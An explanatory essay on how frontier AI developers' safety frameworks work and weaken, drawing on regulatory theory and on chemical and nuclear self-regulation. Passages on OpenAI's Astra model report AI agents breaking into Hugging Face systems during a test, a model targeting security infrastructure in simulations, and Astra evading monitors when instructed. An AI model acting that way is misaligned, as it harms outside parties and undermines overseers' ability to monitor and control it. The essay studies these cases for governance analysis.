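# Self-regulation and light-touch rules for frontier AI developers: how they weaken and how they are enforced

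## What a light-touch safety framework is

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each company writes its own safety framework, and these documents are most of what restrains developers on catastrophic risk. A framework describes which dangerous abilities the developer looks for in its models, how it tests for them, and what it will do if it finds one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. They wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most of this risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

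Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules, check their own compliance and decide what happens after a breach. Under light-touch regulation, the law lets a company choose its own safety measures and mainly requires it to disclose information, report to authorities or follow its own plan. The two are hard to separate for frontier AI because legislators have so far built on documents the companies had already written.

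### Origins

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release and to report publicly on what the models could do. They did not name any test result that would stop a release.

Anthropic added that piece in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of the modern kind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, describe how it worked: Anthropic defined levels of capability, attached required protections to each, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. This is an "if-then" commitment. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it described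 as a "living document".

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the major American developers promised governments that they would maintain and follow such frameworks, in which tiers of risk trigger specific protections. Gallagher's essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* is about that promise and draws on The Midas Project's tracking of company safety policies. By Williams and Freund's count, 11 companies had followed Anthropic by early 2026.

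### The parts of a framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the December 2023 document, is a good example because it has all the usual parts and a model reached the framework's top level in 2026.

OpenAI first chooses which dangers to track. It tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A danger must meet five criteria to be tracked. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Dangers that fall short go onto a research list, without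 High and Critical thresholds. That list includes nuclear weapons and sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a safety test than in real use. Other companies can choose different dangers. Anthropic's version of February 2026 has a category for sabotage by a model with access to sensitive assets and, as Williams and Freund point out, no longer refers to cyber operations.

Each tracked danger then gets capability thresholds, which describe abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, High means that the model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Critical means that it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or that it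 can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. A few thresholds include numbers. For example, one test for Critical self-improvement is a generational advance in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Most thresholds, however, depend on words such as "meaningful", which someone has to interpret.

OpenAI runs capability evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. It starts with automated tests, each with a score fixed beforehand as a warning sign. If those leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", which can involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies, or work by outside evaluators. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort used to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI commits to testing at the strongest settings, with the best available tooling and with a variant of the model that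 rarely refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better technique. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, not just the warning scores.

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI groups safeguards by who or what would cause the harm. It can limit harm from malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring usage, or restricting access to trusted people. It can limit harm from a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, by confining it to a sealed environment, monitoring its reasoning and actions, or requiring a human to approve what it does. A Safeguards Report then lists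 the protections that block each path to harm and estimates the remaining risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, judged version 2 better than its predecessor but complained that it gives no level of assurance, and so "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism seems right based on the text. OpenAI promises to set a measure of success for each safeguard in each deployment, but the framework contains no failure rate or probability that an outsider could hold the company to.

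At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the group's members and chair, makes every final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Anthropic's arrangement differs slightly in that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report if the company's case for going ahead rests partly on how little risk it adds to what competitors already create.

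For major deployments, OpenAI also commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each category and its reasons for deploying, with any redactions it thinks necessary. It will bring in outside evaluators when it judges that a deployment warrants them and they are "available and feasible".

Finally, OpenAI can amend the document by the same route as any other decision, with the Safety Advisory Group reviewing a proposed change and the company's leadership deciding. OpenAI promises to review the document at least once a year. It may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer. Williams and Freund found a similar escape clause in a footnote of Anthropic's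 earlier policy.

### One threshold, from definition to consequence

OpenAI began applying its cyber thresholds in practice in 2026. It classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

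OpenAI released its first model treated as High in February 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company said it could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model called Astra. It acted before confirming whether Astra had that capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and committed to slowing Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

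OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that works by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also begun to monitor every use of Astra with tools, and it estimated that its monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. No regulator imposed these burdens, but the framework was not the only reason for them. OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in July, when agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

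On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported its finding that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control.

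In the same post OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol targeted the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on, but its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to.

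It is unclear whether OpenAI did what the framework required. It delayed parts of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, which is less than a halt in the ordinary sense. But the duty to halt lasts only until the company has specified a Critical standard, and the framework does not define what counts as specifying one. In April 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Instead, it described the safeguards for Critical models in blog posts, and the framework leaves OpenAI to decide whether a blog post is enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, do not include a new version.

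OpenAI has meanwhile argued for a more demanding procedure. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called a safety case an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

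### From voluntary to binding

The loosest arrangement is a joint pledge. The current American example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It has no legal force but has had some effect. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI cited its commitments under the Accord when it gave four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems.

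OpenAI has also made a more specific proposal for shared capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a plan in which each developer would demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models passed the next threshold. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published.

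A company's own framework is more detailed than a pledge. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, described earlier, gives outsiders something definite to compare with the company's conduct, but it gives them no power to compel the company to do anything.

That power begins with a law, such as California's SB 53, that requires a frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places comparable obligations on the companies that sign it. The developer still writes the framework, and it can comply with a different document from the one it had already published. OpenAI (2026) announced a separate compliance document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic had made the same split before SB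 53 took effect. Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance document significantly thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding protections attached to them.

A law can also require an external audit, in which a body outside the company checks the developer's compliance. Illinois's SB 315 is the relevant American measure. Some companies already accept a narrower, voluntary version. Anthropic, for example, has a third party review each year whether it kept its main procedural commitments, not whether its models are safe.

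The most binding arrangement would be government approval before release, like the approval required for new drugs. No American or European law requires this for frontier models. China requires providers of public generative AI services to register with its internet regulator before launch, but that review is largely about content, not catastrophic risk.

### The case for starting this way, and the basic objection

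One argument for company-written rules is that developers understood their systems better than anyone in government, and that conventional regulation could not keep pace with them. Gallagher, a critic of the arrangement, accepts that this was a reasonable case. Another argument is that early laws may get the rules wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed. A framework is a way to act before the evidence is in and revise later. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, considers it a strength of SB 53 that it does not prescribe technical standards. The voluntary documents also gave legislators a starting point, and Williams and Freund trace the laws in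 California, New York and the EU back to them.

The objection is that a company can change its own rule, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause. The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and suppliers of computing power behind frontier training would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Their argument assumes only a competitive market, not bad faith, since a company that stops loses ground to those that continue.

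A company can also avoid its framework's requirements without changing the text, by finding that its model falls short of the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's revision, has written that the old policy created enormous pressure to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. He was defending the change, so his account deserves some caution, but it fits the design of a framework in which the same company writes the threshold, runs the test and bears the burden of a positive result.

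Williams and Freund favour revision, with reservations. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it will not honour, and they expect frameworks that never change to stop being fit for purpose. I doubt the current documents can satisfy both sides.

A company may amend its framework because it has learned that a threshold was badly drawn or because it has found the threshold too expensive. The amendment procedure is the same in both cases, and the new text alone may not show the reason for the change. A law that only requires a developer to follow its own framework does not solve this problem, since the developer can still amend the framework and then follow the new version.

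## What theory predicts about self-regulation

A company that writes its own safety rules will eventually have one that costs more to keep than to break or rewrite. Scholars of regulation studied this problem in mines, food plants and nursing homes long before anyone wrote a safety framework for AI. In their simplest model, the company does whatever it expects to be most profitable. Other models add rivals, inspectors, political campaigns and the possibility that executives act on conscience.

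### The deterrence condition

Suppose a company gains G by breaking a rule, and a penalty of size F follows with probability p. If the company cares only about expected profit, it complies when

p × F ≥ G

In an invented case, a developer gains $50 million by skipping a safeguard and faces a 20% chance of a penalty. To deter the developer, the penalty must be at least $250 million, because 20% of $250 million is $50 million. If the chance falls to 5%, the penalty must be at least $1 billion. A fine legally capped below $50 million would not deter this developer even if the regulator caught every breach.

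The probability p has several parts. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats accountability as having three requirements: outsiders can see what the company did, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. If a breach has a 50% chance of coming to light and the regulator then has a 40% chance of acting, p is 20%. No one can impose a legal penalty for breaking a purely voluntary commitment, so the legal part of p is zero however much outsiders can see. Rost describes AI laboratories' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six he compares, though he made the ratings alone.

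Strict rules can backfire under this model. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) reports a result by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. As a standard gets stricter, the cost of complying rises steeply while the expected penalty stays roughly the same. Companies that still comply do better than before, but others decide to risk the penalty. Past some point, tightening the standard lowers the performance of the industry as a whole.

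The condition assumes that the company knows p and F, is indifferent to risk and cares only about money. Outsiders can get some idea of p and F from enforcement records, but they rarely know G, because the company knows best what a delay would cost and has little reason to tell them.

### A release race between two companies

Competition affects the size of G. Suppose companies A and B are about to release similar models, and each will earn $100 million if they release together. Keeping a certain safeguard costs a company $20 million. A company that drops it while its rival keeps it reaches the market first and takes $50 million of the rival's revenue. Each release without the safeguard also costs both companies an expected $20 million, because an accident would damage trust in the whole industry. These invented figures give the following payoffs, in millions of dollars:

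| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A 80, B 80 | A 10, B 130 |
| **A drops it** | A 130, B 10 | A 60, B 60 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A earns $130 million by dropping it and $80 million by keeping it. If B drops it, A earns $60 million by dropping it and $10 million by keeping it. A gains $50 million from dropping it either way, and so does B. Both therefore drop it and earn $60 million each, although they would have earned $80 million each if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out any harm to people outside the two companies.

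A promise by B alone does not solve the problem, even if B is certain to keep it. A would still rather have 130 than 80, and B would end up with 10. Anthropic made a similar argument about acting alone when it dropped its commitment to pause. Both companies would do better under a rule that bound them both, if the expected penalty for breaking it was at least $50 million. A joint pledge with no penalty would not change the payoffs.

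Reputation can also change the game. Suppose customers react only when they can compare a careless company with a careful one, so a company that drops the safeguard alone loses $60 million in contracts. If those customers stop buying altogether, A earns $70 million by dropping the safeguard alone and $80 million by keeping it alongside B. But if B drops it, A still earns more by dropping it too, $60 million rather than $10 million. Both companies keeping the safeguard and both dropping it are now stable outcomes, and each company will keep it only if it expects the other to do the same. Binding one company is therefore enough to get the other to keep the safeguard, and an outside audit could help even without a fine. If the lost contracts went to the careful rival instead, each company would earn more by keeping the safeguard, whatever the other did.

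Liability makes a company pay for harm to outsiders. Suppose each release without the safeguard causes outsiders an expected $200 million of harm. If courts made the company pay for a quarter of that, the expected bill would cancel the $50 million it gains by skipping the safeguard. Liability is weaker against catastrophes, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

Developers also release models repeatedly, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Suppose that after one company cheats, the other drops the safeguard in every later round. The cheat earns 130 once and 60 from then on, while a company that cooperates earns 80 every time. If d is the weight a company puts on the next round relative to the present one, cooperation pays when

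80 / (1 − d) ≥ 130 + 60d / (1 − d)

This simplifies to d ≥ 5/7, or about 0.71. A company that thinks the current round may decide the whole race will have a much lower d. Cooperation also requires each company to notice when the other cheats, which is hard if the safeguard is internal, such as monitoring what a model does before release.

The model predicts that developers will loosen their safeguards when rivals do. The escape clause in OpenAI's framework permits this but is not evidence that it happens. A test of the prediction would have to examine what developers do after a rival's release and separate imitation from cases where both companies responded to the same new evidence.

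### Responsive regulation

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite were trying to settle an old argument about whether companies obey only when threatened or whether persuasion is enough. They drew on work by John Scholz, who had modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma between a company and its regulator. In Scholz's model, the regulator often does best with a tit-for-tat strategy, in which it cooperates until the company cheats, punishes the cheating, and forgives the company once it complies again.

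Braithwaite arrived at the same strategy through fieldwork in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. He found that some executives cared only about profit, some put patients or safety first, and many behaved differently from one month to the next. Profit-seekers will exploit a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that starts with punishment insults people who were trying to comply, and it spends its budget in court. It also teaches companies to look for loopholes, which the state then tries to close with ever more specific rules.

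Persuasion therefore depends on a credible penalty, even when companies are willing to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience at the American price-control office during the Second World War. He thought that 20% of companies would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat of punishing the dishonest 5% was credible. The figures are one official's impression, but they explain why punishing a few companies can lead many others to comply.

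The regulator should have a range of penalties, which Ayres and Braithwaite draw as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the bottom, where the regulator tries persuasion. A company that keeps refusing to cooperate receives a warning letter, then a civil fine, then a criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown, and finally loses its licence. The middle steps matter because a drastic penalty is hard to use. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a station off the air, it will be politically unable to punish ordinary offences, and the stations know this. An AI regulator whose only power was to ban a model would have the same problem.

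They also propose a pyramid for whole industries. The government begins with self-regulation and moves towards detailed rules and automatic punishment if the industry abuses its freedom. One step up from self-regulation is what they call enforced self-regulation, which works as follows:

1. Each company writes rules suited to its own operations.
2. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after public interest groups have had a chance to comment.
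3. The company pays for its own independent inspection group, and the agency audits that group.
4. The company's compliance director must tell the agency whenever management overrules the group, and commits a crime by failing to do so.
5. The state can punish violations of the company's rules as violations of law.

The case for leaving inspection to the company is that insiders can find problems outsiders cannot. One quality manager told Braithwaite that he suspected his laboratory staff of recording weak samples as full strength, so he slipped understrength product into the tests to see whether they would report it. A government inspector had no legal authority to do that. But a company that can find problems may not be willing to fix them, so the state stays involved in steps 2 to 5.

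California's SB 53 leaves out the approval step, both for a company's original framework and for any amendment to it. That step is the part of the design that could stop a company from weakening its framework and then complying with the weaker version.

Ayres and Braithwaite predict that a regulator with more severe penalties available will need to use them less. Their evidence is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that almost never used their enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or halting production on an oil rig. The data were not enough to tell whether these agencies achieved their goals better than others. An agency may never punish anyone because its industry complies or because it has given up on enforcement. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation* lists later studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review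 of corporate crime deterrence, but he chose the studies himself. A fairer test would compare compliance under regulators with different ranges of penalties, using inspections that did not depend on the regulators' own reports.

The theory also assumes that the company and the regulator will meet again. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails against a profit-seeking company in a one-off encounter. Scholz saw it as an advantage of tit-for-tat that a persistent cheat can exploit the regulator only once. But if that one breach could help someone kill thousands of people, forgiveness and escalation come too late even when the relationship continues, so the regulator needs to check the safeguards beforehand.

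### Management-based regulation

Approving a company's plan makes sense only if a plan is the right thing to regulate. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three points at which a government can intervene. A technology standard specifies the equipment or method a company must use. A performance standard sets a required result, such as a maximum level of emissions, and lets the company decide how to meet it. Management-based regulation requires the company to identify its hazards and plan how to control them, but lets it decide most of the plan's content.

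The best choice depends on what the government can easily find out. A performance standard works well if it can measure the harm. A technology standard works well if companies operate in similar ways and their methods change slowly. Management-based regulation is most useful when neither is true. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of chemical accidents. No simple test can establish that a plant handles its chemicals safely, serious accidents are rare, and plants differ too much for one technical solution to work at all of them.

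Frontier AI resembles the chemical case. Regulators cannot judge safety by waiting to count catastrophes, and a technique they require may be out of date within months. One important difference is the number of plans to review. The American workplace rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 facilities, and Coglianese and Lazer note that approving every plan in advance becomes prohibitively expensive when there are many sites. Only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks, so a government could read every framework if it had staff who could judge them.

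Coglianese and Lazer split the company's decision into planning and implementation to work out what the law should require. When planning reveals measures that save the company money, the law only needs to require a plan. Massachusetts required companies to look for ways to reduce their use of toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out their plans, and about 80% of surveyed facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. When the measures would cost the company money, the government must also enforce implementation, and the deterrence condition applies again. If carrying out the plan would cost the company $50 million, the expected penalty for not doing so must be at least that much.

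Enforcing implementation alone can make things worse by discouraging companies from planning. In one of their examples, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, and a 10% chance that it will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator would then force the company to carry out at a cost of $2 million. The company expects to lose $100,000 on average, even before paying for the planning, so it prefers not to plan. A developer that must add expensive safeguards whenever it finds a dangerous capability has the same reason to test less thoroughly, unless the law also sets a standard for the testing.

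The approach fails when the regulator cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. American meat plants must analyse where contamination could enter their process and control those points. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had an incomplete hazard analysis. The department had inspectors in every plant it oversaw, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Yet salmonella in meat fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, after the rule took effect. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures do not control for other causes, so the drop may not be due to the plans.

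More detailed requirements make plans easier to check but remove the flexibility that justified the approach. Private auditors can add expertise, but an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient. These predictions are fairly easy to check for frontier AI. If the theory is right, independent reviewers should find the weakest work where a hazard is expensive to fix and hard for an outsider to spot.

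### Self-regulation under the threat of law

Companies also restrain themselves when no law yet applies to them. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains this as a way to prevent regulation. Consumers who want regulation have to organise and lobby for it, which is costly. If companies voluntarily do enough of what a law would require, the remaining benefit of a law is no longer worth the cost of lobbying for it.

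Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would be worth $100 million to the public and that campaigning for it would cost $30 million. If companies volunteer measures worth $75 million, a law would add only $25 million, so nobody campaigns. Now suppose a government hostile to regulation takes office and the cost of a successful campaign rises to $60 million. The danger is the same, but companies can cut their voluntary measures to $45 million without prompting a campaign, because a law would add only $55 million.

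Maxwell and colleagues used growth in conservation group membership as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to release less toxic waste. The proxy is imperfect because people who join such groups may also influence companies as customers or employees. Lyon mentions in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that companies may also cut pollution voluntarily to save money, since pollution is often a sign of waste. A company with that motive would keep cutting pollution after the threat of regulation had passed.

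The model suggests that companies put less effort into self-regulation when the threat of legislation recedes, but evidence about a rising threat does not establish this. A factory that has installed a filter may keep using it because the money is already spent. A safety framework seems easier to reverse, because much of its burden lies in future testing, delay and computing power. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing the dates of framework revisions with the progress of legislation, but timing alone would not be enough because competition and AI capabilities change over the same months. It would be more informative to compare what one company promises in two jurisdictions, only one of which is close to passing a law.

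Researchers disagree about whether the public gains from this kind of bargain. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* gives conditions under which voluntary restraint leaves nobody worse off and at least someone better off, once the costs of influencing policy are counted. In de Bettignies and Robinson's less optimistic model, companies sometimes lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from being good citizens under them, so corporate responsibility can raise or lower welfare. The argument for voluntary restraint also depends on the public being able to tell a strong framework from a weak one. If people cannot, a weak framework may forestall legislation as effectively as a strong one.

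### Restraint without a regulator

The strict deterrence condition does not hold for some companies. Braithwaite saw nursing homes agree to expensive improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, and a drug company keep fairly high standards in a country with effectively no drug regulation. He and Brent Fisse also interviewed executives whose companies had been through public scandals. The executives cared deeply about reputation for its own sake, although the publicity had not caused widespread financial damage.

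If R is the amount the company would give up to protect its reputation or do what its managers think is right, the condition for compliance becomes p × F + R ≥ G. If G is $50 million and R is $30 million, a 20% chance of a penalty requires a fine of only $100 million instead of $250 million. But Ayres and Braithwaite found that some managers act responsibly only until the money at stake passes a certain level. Such restraint is most reliable when safeguards cost little, and delaying a frontier model for a long time is expensive. Their fieldwork does not estimate how common each type of manager is.

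Staff can discourage a breach by refusing to go along with it or by telling someone. Coal mine safety directors sometimes took inspectors aside and showed them hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. Nursing home inspectors got a useful tip from an employee on almost every visit. In both cases, employees could tell an inspector who had the power to insist on repairs. So the cases show that staff pressure made regulation work better, but they are weaker evidence that it could replace regulation.

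Customers punish failures they can notice and trace. Coglianese and Lazer point out that even in the food industry, where an unsafe product can ruin a company, contamination is often hard to trace to a particular plant, which weakens the incentive to prevent it. An AI company's customers will notice if its model is unreliable, but they have less reason to notice weak protection against a stranger using the model to plan an attack.

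Insurers have a more direct interest because they pay for accidents. The US Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with using insurers' loss-prevention engineers to check chemical plants, and a regulator can use a company's refusal to be audited to decide where to inspect. For insurers' checks to work without a regulator, the company must need insurance, and the insurer must be able to charge careless companies more. Past losses help insurers set those prices for chemical plants, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by frontier AI.

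## What self-regulation did in older industries

Several industries have tried versions of the arrangements described above. American chemical companies and nuclear utilities set up their own safety programmes after accidents. Boeing's employees certified aircraft on behalf of the federal regulator, and Britain's bank regulator left most judgments about risk to the banks' managers. The chemical programme offers the best statistical evidence because many companies stayed out of it and researchers could compare them with members.

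### Chemicals: Responsible Care

After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, Americans lost confidence in the whole chemical industry. The share who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to take part.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. The program's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no performance levels. For example, a company had to reduce its waste continually, but it chose the amount and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the trade association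 that ran the program described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes.

The study used reports of toxic releases that the US Environmental Protection Agency had collected since 1987. The reports covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and sector would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

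Members were dirtier than comparable companies at the start and improved more slowly afterwards. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept to about their earlier pace. The difference in improvement lost its statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it has little power to detect an effect. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed it down.

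If companies joined because they found pollution hard to cut, a simple comparison also makes the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this self-selection with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For instance, political pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join but would not by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

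That method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to Louisiana. The size of the effect also depends on the statistical model. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and found increases of 7–9% in air pollution only under some specifications. None of these results shows that the programme reduced pollution on average.

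The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. The programme may have worked for accidents but not for routine pollution because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms neighbours.

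From 2005 the association made outside certification mandatory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. This may be because certifiers checked management systems rather than results. Certification is now routine. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* counts nearly 1,200 facilities with third-party audits. It reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions fell by 45% after 2017 while their hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%, but it gives no figures for non-members.

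Responsible Care may still have protected the chemical industry's reputation, which was what its founders most wanted. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that accidents at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry created its self-regulatory body. A programme can do this without making its members cleaner, and King and Lenox warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike.

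### Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on the accident had concluded that meeting government requirements was not enough and that the industry should enforce higher standards of its own.

GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how INPO worked alongside the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months against performance objectives that went beyond the legal minimum, but it had no legal authority. The NRC issued licences, carried out its own inspections and fined companies that broke its rules.

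INPO's power came from other utilities, which supplied staff for its inspection teams. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority. It could take a complaint as far as a company's board and press for a change of leadership. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems.

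A bad evaluation also cost money. INPO sent its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer sponsored by the utilities, and World Nuclear News notes that a plant's numerical rating influenced the cost of its cover. INPO could also turn to the NRC. According to King and Lenox, it twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown.

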